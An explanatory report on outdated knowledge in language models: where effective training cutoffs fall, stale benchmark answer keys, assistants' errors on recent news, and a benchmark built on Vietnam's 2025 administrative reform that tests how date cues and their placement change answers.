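With the scores in order of event date, an algorithm looks for the places where the average drops. A simple version adds up the squared distances of the scores from their average. For example, the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an average of 1, and the squared distances add up to 6. If the algorithm splits the list in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the sum falls by 4.5 to 1.5. Each break adds a fixed penalty, so the algorithm accepts this one if the penalty is below 4.5. The user does not have to set the number of breaks in advance.

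| Model | Reported cutoff | Earlier break | Last break | Cutoff the model itself gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 | December 2024 | April 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | – | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024 | June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 |
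| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | – | September 2023 | September 2021 |

The last break is close to the reported cutoff for half of these models. It falls seven months before the reported cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten months before it for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for locating the break, since gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the reported one.

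The earlier breaks are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that this pattern may reflect separate phases of training, with less material in the later phase. But in their results, twelve models from nine developers have their first break in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all finished a phase of training in the same month. A shared source of web text or a change in the questions at about that date might explain it. The questions can't simply have become too hard for every model, because GPT-4o and both Grok models have no such break. Until someone explains the coincidence, the last break is safer to use.

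Some noise is unavoidable because a model can guess correctly, as it would half the time when asked which of two players won a tennis match. One model that Pęzik and colleagues examined closely earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, but that is too few lucky answers to hide a drop of this size.

The models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions beyond the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of them and gpt-oss-120b only 32%. The higher rate probably does not carry over to questions about organisations. A model without the news can detect that it has no answer when asked who was shot outside a hotel on a given day, but when asked who runs a department, it has a name, and nothing in the question indicates that the name is out of date.

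Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre in factory workers' blood called for action. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt about them, although the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. This is only one anecdote, but most of the audits contain nothing as close to advice.

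An auditor could date a model's knowledge of a single company in the same way, with search switched off. If a model can name Denise Dresser as OpenAI's chief revenue officer in February 2026 but can't name Dali Rajic in September, its knowledge of that post ends somewhere between those months. The estimate can't be more precise than the gaps between publicly reported changes, and few companies have one every month. When a state replaces its whole administrative hierarchy on one day, as Vietnam did in 2025, the auditor can ask thousands of questions whose answers changed on the same date.

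### Which companies and which years a model knows

Testing a model on news events reveals little about how well it knows ordinary companies. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models on 17,621 companies listed on American stock exchanges. They asked 197,011 questions, each about one company's revenue in one financial year between 1980 and 2022. They counted an answer within 10% of the true figure as correct and any other number as a hallucination. The remaining replies contained no number. Four models answered the full set in February 2025, and three costlier models answered a sample of 8,600 questions.

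The models were much more likely to be right about larger companies. A company with ten times the market value had 2.7 times the odds of a correct answer from Llama 3 70B, and 2.5 times the odds from GPT-4o. If Llama answers correctly about 20% of the time for a smaller company, that implies about 41% for one ten times larger.

Wrong numbers also became more common with size, though much more slowly, with odds 1.2 times as high for Llama 3 70B and 1.1 times for GPT-4o. Shah and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to hallucinate about larger companies. That is true per question asked, but a user who already has a number needs to know how often the numbers given are right. Suppose that for a smaller company the model gives the right number 20% of the time, a wrong one 40% of the time and none otherwise. With the factors for Llama 3 70B, the shares for a company ten times larger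 would be about 41% and 45%, so 48% of the numbers given would be right, up from 33%. However, the model would give no answer less often, so users would less often be warned that it may not know.

Investor attention had weaker effects. Shah and colleagues measured it by the number of people who held a company's shares on the trading app Robinhood, downloads of its official filings, and readership of news about it on Bloomberg terminals. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies) in Robinhood holders multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.1 for Llama 3 70B and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini. More downloads improved accuracy a little, and Bloomberg readership made almost no difference. The models were slightly less accurate about companies with hard-to-read filings. Each regression included only one characteristic, so part of the apparent effect of attention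 may be due to company size.

Llama 3 70B was more accurate on companies' recent revenues than on their older ones. It gave the correct revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 and 6% in 1995. This is the reverse of what would happen if older text dominated in the simplest sense. The trend was the same among 430 companies that had been listed throughout the 43 years, so the arrival of new companies does not explain it. Since the mid-1990s American companies have filed their accounts online, and far more text exists about their recent years.

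Accuracy then fell again for 2021 and 2022 in every model. Shah and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that text about a year keeps appearing after the year has ended. Large American companies usually report revenue for the two previous years alongside the current one, so the 2018 figure also appears in the accounts for 2019 and 2020. By October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, the 2022 figure had appeared in only one set of annual accounts. If so, a model will tend to know the last year before its cutoff less well than the few years before that, but older text will have no advantage over recent text in general.

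The study did not test the temporal default, the tendency to give the older of two facts when a question names no date. Every question named a year, so the 2017 and 2022 figures were each correct answers to their own questions. Testing the default would require asking for "the company's revenue" without naming a year and seeing which figure the model gives.

Shah and colleagues also ran a small test of advice. They asked GPT-4o to recall the revenue of 2,751 companies, forecast the next year's revenue, and either recommend buying or selling the shares or say that it had too little information. It said it had too little information more often for small companies and recommended buying more often for large ones. A tenfold increase in market value raised the odds of a "buy" by only about 8%. The test does not establish that missing revenue figures caused this pattern, because other factors could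 lead a model to favour famous companies.

### When the answer key is out of date

An audit of current facts needs current answers, which popular tests often lack. The best-known example is the question of which country has the most people. India has overtaken China, but the official answer in a 2023 test is still China, so a model that answers India loses a point.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is in five widely used sets of factual questions from 2017 to 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, which made up 2% to 20% of each set. A program then searched Wikipedia and the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. People checked 105 of the results and found that about 90% were accurate.

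The official answer disagreed with the search result for between 24% and 64% of these questions. Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024 with both the official answers and the search results. GPT-4o-mini was affected most on the Natural Questions set, where 24% of its answers to these questions matched the current facts but were marked wrong. Only about a tenth of the questions in that set have answers that can change, so the model's overall score would fall by roughly 2.5 points. The same problem could determine the result of an audit made up entirely of questions about office holders.

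The highest of these figures, 64% for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the search results on 77.8% of those questions and with the official answers on 73.3%, so it must have agreed with both on at least 51%. The two sources must therefore agree on at least 51% of the questions, but a 64% disagreement rate would mean they agree on only 36%. Some of the disagreement must come from the automatic comparison, which may have treated a bare "yes" and a full sentence as different answers.

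BoolQ also supplies a passage of text with each question, which allowed Jiang and colleagues to test what an old document does to an answer. They took the share of answers that matched current facts and subtracted the share that matched the official answers. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini scored +4.4 points, which means that it leaned towards the present. With the passage it scored −14.9. Seven of the eight models moved the same way, by between 4 and 21 points, and Llama 2 barely changed. (The appendix describes these changes as increases, but the published numbers fall.)

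So an old page in the prompt can make a model abandon a newer answer that it would otherwise give. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because about a tenth of the search results are wrong, and where the old answer is still correct, a model that uses the passage correctly will also move towards it. Later experiments with outdated documents control for this more tightly.

An audit of a model's knowledge of office holders or headcounts should store a date with every answer. An answer key written in July 2026 would list Demis Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and using it from August would penalise the models with the newest knowledge. Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem, since a company's revenue in 2017 will not change. But users of an assistant rarely name a date, so an audit limited to fixed-date questions leaves out the undated ones they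 usually ask.

### What assistants do in practice

Reports on assistants in everyday use cover undated questions, but with much less control. In January 2023 Semafor's *ChatGPT knows Elon Musk is Twitter’s CEO* reported that ChatGPT gave 2021 as the end of its training data but still named Musk, who had taken over in late 2022. Its answers also included the death of Queen Elizabeth II. Yet it named Jair Bolsonaro as president of Brazil, where Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had won the 2022 election. Its answers about these three heads of large organisations did not fit a single cutoff date. OpenAI did not comment, so the source of the newer facts is unknown.

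Assistants that search the web can in principle answer from pages that are minutes old. In January 2026, on the morning news broke that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, the magazine Wired asked four of them about it. According to an extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, and also tried the search service Perplexity. Claude and Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT replied "That didn’t happen" and blamed sensational headlines for the confusion, while Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

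The critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, argues that language models are inevitably stuck at the time of their training and that companies merely patch one error after another. A model's weights are fixed when training ends, but this does not explain why the four assistants differed, since all of them rest on models whose training ended before that morning. The difference more likely depends on whether each assistant ran a search and relied on the result. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) makes the related point that companies have not necessarily optimised these products for questions about the news.

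Reports conflict on how long the error lasted. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours later and thought OpenAI had already fixed it. But Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, reported on 5 January that ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculation, while Perplexity now confirmed it. The tests may have used different wording or different versions of the product, and the same assistant can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

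*Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a Tom's Guide test from September 2026, shows how unevenly search can work within one assistant. The journalist asked five questions about recent news and products. ChatGPT answered all five correctly, Gemini four and Claude two, although Claude had search enabled. The article gives the version as Claude 4.6, which was not Anthropic's newest. The 4.6 models' training data ended months before the summer 2026 World Cup, yet Claude correctly named the winner, so it must have had newer information, most likely from a search. It also described a new feature of Apple's latest phone software, but it named the iPhone 17 as the newest iPhone after Apple had announced the 18.

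An assistant can thus give a current answer and a stale one within minutes, in the same tone. A user who has seen it cite this week's news has little reason to suspect that the next reply is out of date. The five questions are far too few to rank the three assistants, and the article records one answer to each. Reports like these can show that an error occurs but not how often, partly because correct answers are rarely reported.

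In December 2024 the BBC asked four AI assistants questions about the news and gave them access to its website. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) reports that 51% of the answers had problems and that a fifth contained clear factual errors. Some of these errors were outdated claims. According to PPC Land's *BBC study reveals high error rates in AI assistants news reporting*, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot presented Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office. Sunak had stopped being prime minister five months earlier and Sturgeon had stopped being Scotland's first minister twenty-one months earlier, and the BBC's website had reported both departures at length. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* notes the BBC's caution that the scale of such errors was unknown. The review also did not measure how often human journalists make similar mistakes.

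The BBC repeated the exercise in 2025 with the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July, according to the BBC/EBU team's toolkit. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of answers had a significant problem of any kind, including poor sourcing. Bersin (2025), in *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers*, mentions wrong answers about who was Pope or Germany's chancellor. Both posts had changed hands in May 2025, so those answers may have been only weeks out of date.

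EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* found that a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, "such as hallucinated and/or outdated information". This is the report's closest figure for staleness, but it counts stale and invented answers together, so the share of stale answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to a fifth. It also doesn't separate a model that never searched from one that searched and found an old page. To tell these apart, a reviewer would need to ask each question several times with search on and off, and record which pages the assistant opened and when they were written.

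## A hierarchy replaced on one day: Vietnam's 2025 reform

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam replaced almost its entire territorial administration. The country went from 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 communes (the lowest level of government, including urban wards and townships) with 3,321. In management terms, the reform removed a layer and widened the span of control. An average province used to contain 11 districts, each with about 14 communes, and now it contains 98 communes directly. Every postal address lost its district, and most also got a new commune name.

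Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, used the reform to test what language models know and whether they apply it. All the changes took effect on the same day, and Vietnam's National Statistics Office publishes a table that assigns every old commune to its successor, so the correct answers can be looked up. Phan and Nguyen compared this table with an independently compiled one, and the two matched on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs.

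The reform left eleven provinces unmerged, and 127 communes kept their name and type without merging or splitting. These units serve as a control group. A model that gives the old province for a merged unit may be out of date, but old training data would not explain errors about the unchanged units.

The National Assembly adopted the new map of provinces on 12 June, and the press reported the plans before they took effect. Training data that ended that month could therefore include the main change without the details, which makes the start date a slightly imprecise cutoff.

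### One address, many questions

The benchmark contains 7,995 questions in Vietnamese, ranging from how many provinces there are to how to convert a complete address. It stores both the old and the new answer for nearly every question whose answer changed, so the scoring can separate outdated answers from invented ones.

One of its addresses is number 35, hamlet 11, Bình Mỹ commune, Bắc Tân Uyên district, Bình Dương province. The house number and hamlet are made up, but the administrative units are real. Bình Dương is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, which ranks as a province, and Bình Mỹ's successor is Bình Cơ. The table applies the benchmark's main question types to this address.

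| Question | Current answer | Stale answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which provincial-level unit is the area of Bình Dương province in? | Ho Chi Minh City | Bình Dương |
| Which province is Bình Mỹ commune, Bắc Tân Uyên district, Bình Dương province, in? | Ho Chi Minh City | Bình Dương |
| The same question without the words "Bình Dương province" | Ho Chi Minh City | Bình Dương |
| Which commune-level unit is the area of Bình Mỹ commune in? | Bình Cơ | Bình Mỹ |
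| How do you write the old address in the two-level structure? | Bình Cơ, Ho Chi Minh City | the old address |

Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models short questions of this sort in three versions. The plain version has no cue. The date cue adds "As of" and a post-reform month and year. The reform cue adds "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units". The rest of the question stays the same, including a request to reply with the name only.

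A model passes the test for knowledge of the reform if, when given the reform cue, it gives only the new province for at least half of a set of communes whose old province was merged into one with a different name. Most models answered for 80 such communes. Phan and Nguyen set this threshold after a pilot with one model and before scoring the main runs.

The reform cue mentions a reorganisation, so a model may correctly guess from it that Bình Dương joined its much larger neighbour. Three models that failed the test gained between 19 and 43 percentage points from the reform cue, probably by guessing this way. The date cue doesn't mention any change, and the same three models got at most 8% right with it. A gain from the date cue is therefore better evidence that the model already had the new fact.

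In a separate set of runs, 12 models answered the full benchmark or a sample of it. For these runs, Phan and Nguyen sorted the communes into a 2×2 table by whether the province changed and whether the commune itself changed. Both changed for Bình Mỹ, and neither changed for Mù Cả in Lai Châu province. Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang. The remaining cell holds communes that changed while their province stayed the same.

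### Knowing the reform without using it

Twenty of the 67 models passed the test. Three other runs did not count because they returned too many empty answers. Two of them would otherwise have passed, so the true number may be higher. Of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran on local machines, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B gave answers that reflected the reform. The others gave the new province for at most 5% of the communes under any cue.

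Nine of the twenty are Claude models, so the group is less varied than its size suggests. Answers from Anthropic's four oldest models in the study did not reflect the reform. Two of these were the 4.6 models, whose training data ended in August 2025 according to the company's help page, a month after the new provinces were created. This looks like another case of an effective cutoff earlier than the reported one.

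Without a cue, 14 of the 20 informed models showed the temporal default, naming only the new province for at most 11% of the communes. Six of the 20 reached 100% with the date cue, and eight did with the reform cue.

When asked directly which province the area of Bình Dương or another abolished province now belonged to, GPT-6 named the right successor for all 29, without any cue. When asked about a commune inside one of those provinces, it gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. The model could report the mergers but usually did not apply them to the places affected. Someone who tested it only with questions about the provinces themselves would conclude that its knowledge was current, but a user who typed in an old address would usually get the old province back.

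Some models still made many errors with the date cue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 45% right with it and 68% with the reform cue, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 20% and 78%. These models seem to have learned the new map less well and to need a stronger hint to produce it.

The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are, because an answer that names both provinces doesn't count as correct. Such answers were rare outside the Claude family, but Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers. Only 2% of its answers were strictly correct, yet 86% contained the new province. A person who reads an answer that names both provinces learns about the merger, but a delivery program that takes the first name it finds gets the wrong province. The share of answers that name only the old province better measures harm to a reader, because those answers give no sign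 that they are out of date. That share ranged from 14% to 100% across the 14 models.

The wording of the question may also prompt the old answer. Bắc Tân Uyên district no longer exists, so a model could reasonably read a question that mentions it as being about the past. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about communes by their new names and left out the districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85–93% of their answers, so the old wording probably explains much of the effect for them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%, so the old wording cannot fully explain the effect for these two models.

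A meaningless prefix helps test whether any extra words at the start of the question have the same effect as a date. When the question left out the old province, this prefix added at most 5 points to accuracy. The Vietnamese for "currently" had a much larger effect on three of the Claude models, which then gave the new province first in at least 92% of their answers. But when the question included the old province, the meaningless prefix raised the share of answers with the new province first from 65% to 92% for Opus 5.5. Part of the apparent effect of a date on that question is therefore unrelated to time.

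Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may follow the old map because much more text describes it, but they did not examine any training data. Experiments on models' internal workings can test this explanation more directly.

### The merger is known better than its consequences

Models did much worse on communes, the lowest units in the hierarchy, than on the provinces discussed so far. Even with the reform cue, Claude Opus 5.5 named the new commune for 65% of renamed communes, Fable 5.1 for 46% and GPT-6 for 40%, although all three knew the successor of every vanished province. Some replies were empty, so these figures are minimums. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer knew the new province of 68–84% of communes but the new name of at most 4%.

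The likely reason is that less is written about communes than about provinces. A national newspaper will report that Bình Dương has joined Ho Chi Minh City, but few people outside the area write about Bình Mỹ's new name, and most communes have no Wikipedia article. A model trained on text about the merger can infer that Bình Mỹ is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, but it cannot infer the new name, Bình Cơ, which has to come from a document.

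The seven small models in the 2×2 comparison had no knowledge of the reform. They answered correctly for 73–91% of the units where nothing had changed, but for only 0–1% of those where the province and commune had both changed. In the second group, 88–95% of their answers described the old map. The high score on unchanged units doesn't show much knowledge of Vietnam, because the question names the unit and a model can answer correctly by repeating that name.

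Muse-Glimmer had learned about the reform but got only 40% of the unchanged units right. When asked for the successor of a commune that still existed, it gave a different commune 80% of the time, apparently because it had learned that communes had changed but not which ones.

### Where the date has to stand

A developer who wants current answers will probably start by telling the model the date. Anthropic's website and apps already do this in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen tested whether this is enough by asking about 80 communes without naming the old province. They also compared runs with reasoning, where the model first worked through the problem in writing, to runs where it answered at once.

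The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province.

| Where the date stood | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of …" at the start of the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | none for seven of eight models |
| Result of a date tool, or an earlier message | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, the only model tested |

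With no date, the shares were 78–100%, so putting today's date in the system prompt made little difference to most models that answered at once. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose shares with the date were 19% and 31%. When the question gave the date instead, using "as of", GPT-6's share fell by 74 points.

Both the position and the wording of the date matter. In runs without reasoning, "today is …" in the question helped six of eight models. The "as of" wording in the system prompt helped only three of the eight and made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly worse. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the time of the conversation, while a date in the question sets the period the answer should describe. A model given a late-2026 date in its system prompt can still treat a question about Bắc Tân Uyên district as one about 2024.

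Reasoning helps a model apply a date it has, but it doesn't remove the default. With no cue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone for 51% of communes when it answered at once and for 9% when it reasoned, mostly because it then named both provinces with the old one first. A low share of purely old answers can be misleading. With reasoning on and today's date in the system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no purely old answers, but 96% of its answers named both provinces, nearly always with the old one first.

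A tool that returns the current date did not help much either. Phan and Nguyen gave six models access to such a tool, with reasoning off and no instruction to use it. Five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. It applied the date in most answers only when it could reason and was told to call the tool, and even then 29% of its answers gave only the old province. The models evidently did not recognise that the date mattered for these questions.

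Open models come with a chat template, code that arranges the messages before the model reads them, and some templates insert today's date even if nobody in the conversation wrote it. Muse-Glimmer's template states the date and the model's knowledge cutoff. With this block in place, the model gave the new province alone for 55% of the communes in the main test. When Phan and Nguyen removed the block, this fell to 9%, and 89% of the answers named only the old province. When they put in a date from before the reform, 99% of the answers named only the old province. A company that replaces the template with its own could therefore cause the model to name old provinces more often without noticing.

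For this one model, putting a date before the conversation worked quite well. The model may have seen many examples in that format during training, but the study doesn't test this.

### Damage to units that did not change

A cue that prompts a model to use the new map can also make it change details that stayed the same. With either the date cue or the reform cue, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost 18–21 points on communes whose province had kept its name, because they placed them in a neighbouring province. When the question left out the province, they lost 22–28 points. GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the larger Claude models shifted by at most 3 points.

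Even some of the stronger models scored lower on commune names when given a cue. On communes that had not been renamed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 22 points with the date cue and 33 with the reform cue. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 61 points with the reform cue when it reasoned. These models had learned that most communes had new names, and they made up new names for communes that had kept their old ones.

Phan and Nguyen also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with access to the date, to rewrite each question before another model answered it. This reduced the number of purely old answers for all six answering models but lowered their scores on unchanged units by 8–12 points. In 7 of the 80 questions, the rewriting model added the old province as if it were fact.

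Whether a cue is worth using therefore depends on how much has changed. Suppose it adds g points of accuracy on changed units and costs l points on the rest. It pays on average only if the share of units that changed is above

l ÷ (g + l)

A cue that raises accuracy by 80 points on units that changed and lowers it by 20 points on units that didn't will improve average accuracy only if more than 20% of units changed. Nearly 99% of Vietnam's communes changed, so almost any cue that improves answers about changed communes would raise average accuracy there. In a company that moves 5 of its 50 departments, a cue with the same 80-point gain and 20-point loss would lower average accuracy by 10 points, since 0.1 × 80 = 8 and 0.9 × 20 = 18.

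### Old and new pages in the same prompt

A model that did not learn about the reform in training needs a document to answer questions about it. When Phan and Nguyen gave the seven small models a passage written after the reform, they answered 71–98% of the sampled questions correctly. When the prompt also contained a passage from before the reform, 14–30% of their answers were stale. Adding dates to the passages reduced this by at most 4 percentage points. The five models that had learned about the reform in training gave stale answers in 0–5% of cases.

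The small models were more easily misled when the two passages differed in style. In some prompts, the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt, while the old passage was a short text generated from the official tables and stated the answer more plainly. With these prompts, the small models gave the old answer to 32–62% of the questions, compared with 1–16% for the informed models.

So knowledge of the reform may help a model avoid being misled by old pages, but the two groups also differ in size and in who made them, and either difference could explain the gap. The prompts were easier than a real search, because for 79% of the questions the new passage was one of the generated texts, which are much tidier than a government web page or an office memo.

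### Date hints in other studies

Other researchers have tried date hints on different material and mostly found small benefits. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a set of up to 922 questions from announcements by the cloud-computing services AWS (Amazon) and Azure (Microsoft) and disease reports from the World Health Organization. A typical question asks for a storage limit that Amazon has since raised. Twelve models answered 12–51% of the open questions correctly and 53–76% when they could choose from a list. When a model had given an outdated answer, it picked the current one from the list 32–45% of the time, depending on the subject. Some of those choices must have been lucky guesses, but the pattern resembles the one in Vietnam, where models could recognise a newer fact that they didn't give on their own.

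Adding the current date to the prompt generally did not help these models, but naming the product, the topic and the exact property in question helped by up to 11 points. A date produced large gains in the Vietnamese study, and two differences between the studies may explain why. According to Phan and Nguyen, the date that Nakshatri and colleagues supplied fell before the models' cutoffs, so it did little to steer a model towards its newest information. The Vietnamese gains also come only from models that had shown they knew the reform. A date cannot help a model recall a storage limit it never learned, and averages over all questions include many such cases.

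Phan and Nguyen also report that Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) found mostly small gains from adding a line with the date and the model's cutoff to questions about facts that changed in 2025.

An earlier study, *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), found that models did up to 35% worse when a question used "4 years ago" than when it named the year. Both models in that comparison gave 2021 as the current year, so they could not reliably work out which year was meant. Current models may do better, since "currently" worked as well as a date for three of the Claude models on questions about Vietnam, but a written date is still less likely to cause errors.

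A date can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same science, mathematics, programming and translation tasks, changing only the date in the system prompt to cover every day of 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst day was as large as 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics, though two ordinary days would differ by less. No date was reliably better than another. Rewording the system prompt in six ways produced about as much variation in the one model they checked. The models seem to react to any small change in the text, including the daily change of date.

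Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, counted how many answers changed between right and wrong when they switched between two dates from 2024 to 2026. In the median case, 6.6% of answers changed, but the total score moved by only about 2 points because gains and losses largely cancelled out. On a set of 80 communes, 6.6% would be about five answers. The reform cue raised accuracy by 48–100 points, or at least 38 answers out of 80, in the informed models that Phan and Nguyen reached through online services, so such noise can't explain the main result. It could explain some of the differences of a few points between placements.

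The same problem affects anyone who audits a model's knowledge of organisations. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixes the date by default. Providers may also add a date to the prompt. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent Qwen3 an empty system prompt through a reseller, it replied with the correct date. An auditor who thinks a question is undated should first ask the model for today's date.

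### From communes to departments

All the Vietnamese results come from one reform in one language. Phan and Nguyen generated the questions from templates, whereas real users abbreviate, misspell and mix old names with new ones. They also designed the experiments on date placement after seeing the main results, so those findings need to be repeated on new material. They did most runs only once. When they repeated some of them three times, overall rates moved by up to 10 points, and they calculate that a set of 80 communes can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The difference between putting the date in the system prompt and putting it in the question was well above 20 points for GPT-6. For the Chinese model HY4 it was 8 points, which could be chance.

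A company's reorganisation, like Vietnam's, usually takes effect on a set day. It moves many people and teams at once, and the announcement gets more attention than the details. Staff go on using the old names. If a new hire asks who approves contracts "for the Northern division" three months after the company abolished it, the name may lead the assistant to answer from the old structure, just as the name of an abolished district did. Someone who writes "as of November 2026, who approves contracts for the Leeds office?" avoids the obsolete name and puts the date at the start of the question, where it worked best.

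Including a date in the question will help only if the model's training data covered the reorganisation. Vietnam's reform affected a whole country and was national news, yet most of the 67 models had not learned about it. The internal restructuring of a 300-person firm leaves no public trace, so the firm's assistant has an old version of the structure at best, and a date in the question may even encourage it to invent a new one. The closest corporate equivalent to Vietnam's reform is a large public company whose restructuring was reported in the press. A model may well have learned that two of its divisions merged, but not which manager now runs the combined purchasing team.

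The benchmark tests names and places, but users usually want advice. An assistant that gives the old province for Bình Mỹ would presumably send a resident to the wrong office for a permit, though Phan and Nguyen did not ask the models for such advice. They did check whether asking for only a name had caused the outdated answers. Three models that were allowed to answer more freely wrote longer replies, but 95–100% of those replies still named only the old province.

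An employer has an advantage over an outside auditor because its personnel system records the old and new structures and the date of the switch. It could list fifty teams that moved and fifty that did not, and ask the assistant about each one with and without a date in the question. Without the teams that did not move, the employer would not notice if the assistant, like Muse-Glimmer, answered as if every team had moved.

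## Experiments inside models: why the old answer wins and whether it can be detected

A model can name a former chief executive because it fails to give a newer name that was in its training data, or because the data ended before the change. Suppose a company changed its chief executive in 2021 and again in 2026, and a model's training data ended in 2025. If the model names the person who left in 2021, it has given the older name even though its data had included the successor's for four years. A better question may get it to name the successor. If it names the person who left in 2026, it has given the latest answer it could have learned, and only newer text can supply the current name.

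Both failures occurred with Vietnam's reform. GPT-6 had learned about the province mergers but usually did not use that information, and most of the small models had never learned about them.

Two research groups have looked for traces of these failures in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. This requires open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models they used have between 1.5 and 9 billion weights and came out in 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the assistants people use in 2026.

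### When the model has the newer fact and ranks it second

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,746 changes of office holder that took place between 2010 and 2024, collected from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They involve heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches, but only 208 involve chief executives. Every outgoing holder had served at least 180 days, long enough for people to write about them.

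The researchers tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to hold a conversation. For each change they compared the probabilities of two names, the old holder and the new one, after the question q ("Who is the chief executive of X?") and after a version with a date cue c ("As of 2022, who was the chief executive of X?"). The date always fell within the new holder's term. A model has a conflict if

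P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

In words, the older name is more probable when the question has no date, and the newer name is much more probable when it has one. In the measurements, "much more" became "more". A name's score is the average log probability of its tokens, which makes long and short names comparable.

Both inequalities could hold for a model that had never learned either name and happened to rank one above the other. Hossain and colleagues therefore kept a record only if the newer name scored at least −3 after the dated question, which corresponds to about 5% per token. A two-token name whose second token is almost certain given the first can pass this filter even if the first token has a probability of e^(−6), or one in 400, so passing is much weaker evidence than writing the name. When the researchers let the models write freely, the models often produced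 definitions and other text instead of a name, and nothing the researchers tried made them produce the newer holder consistently.

| Model | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among those records | Conflicts that a short date prefix reverses | Conflicts that patching reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
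| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

The conflict rate rises down the table, but the models differ in size, training data and cutoff, so the study can't show which of these matters. Moving the filter's threshold changes the rates without changing the order much.

By definition, a dated question brings out the newer name in every conflict. The figure for the date prefix in the fourth column is only 61–81% because it comes from a second wording, in which the researchers put "In 2022:" in front of the undated question. With that small change of phrasing, the newer name did not appear in between a fifth and two fifths of the conflicts. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact, without giving a date, reversed only 15–42%.

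Such conflicts explain little of the staleness in these models, by the study's own counts. Asked without a date, all four models scored the older name higher in 53–54% of the 8,746 records, or about 4,700 each. Of those records, Llama-3.1-8B met both inequalities in 642 (before the filter), or about one in seven, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in 209, or about one in 22. In the rest of those records, the older name stayed ahead even with a date in the question. Hossain and colleagues describe the outdated answer as a preference and not a gap in knowledge. That is fair for the cases they studied, but they selected those cases for having that property.

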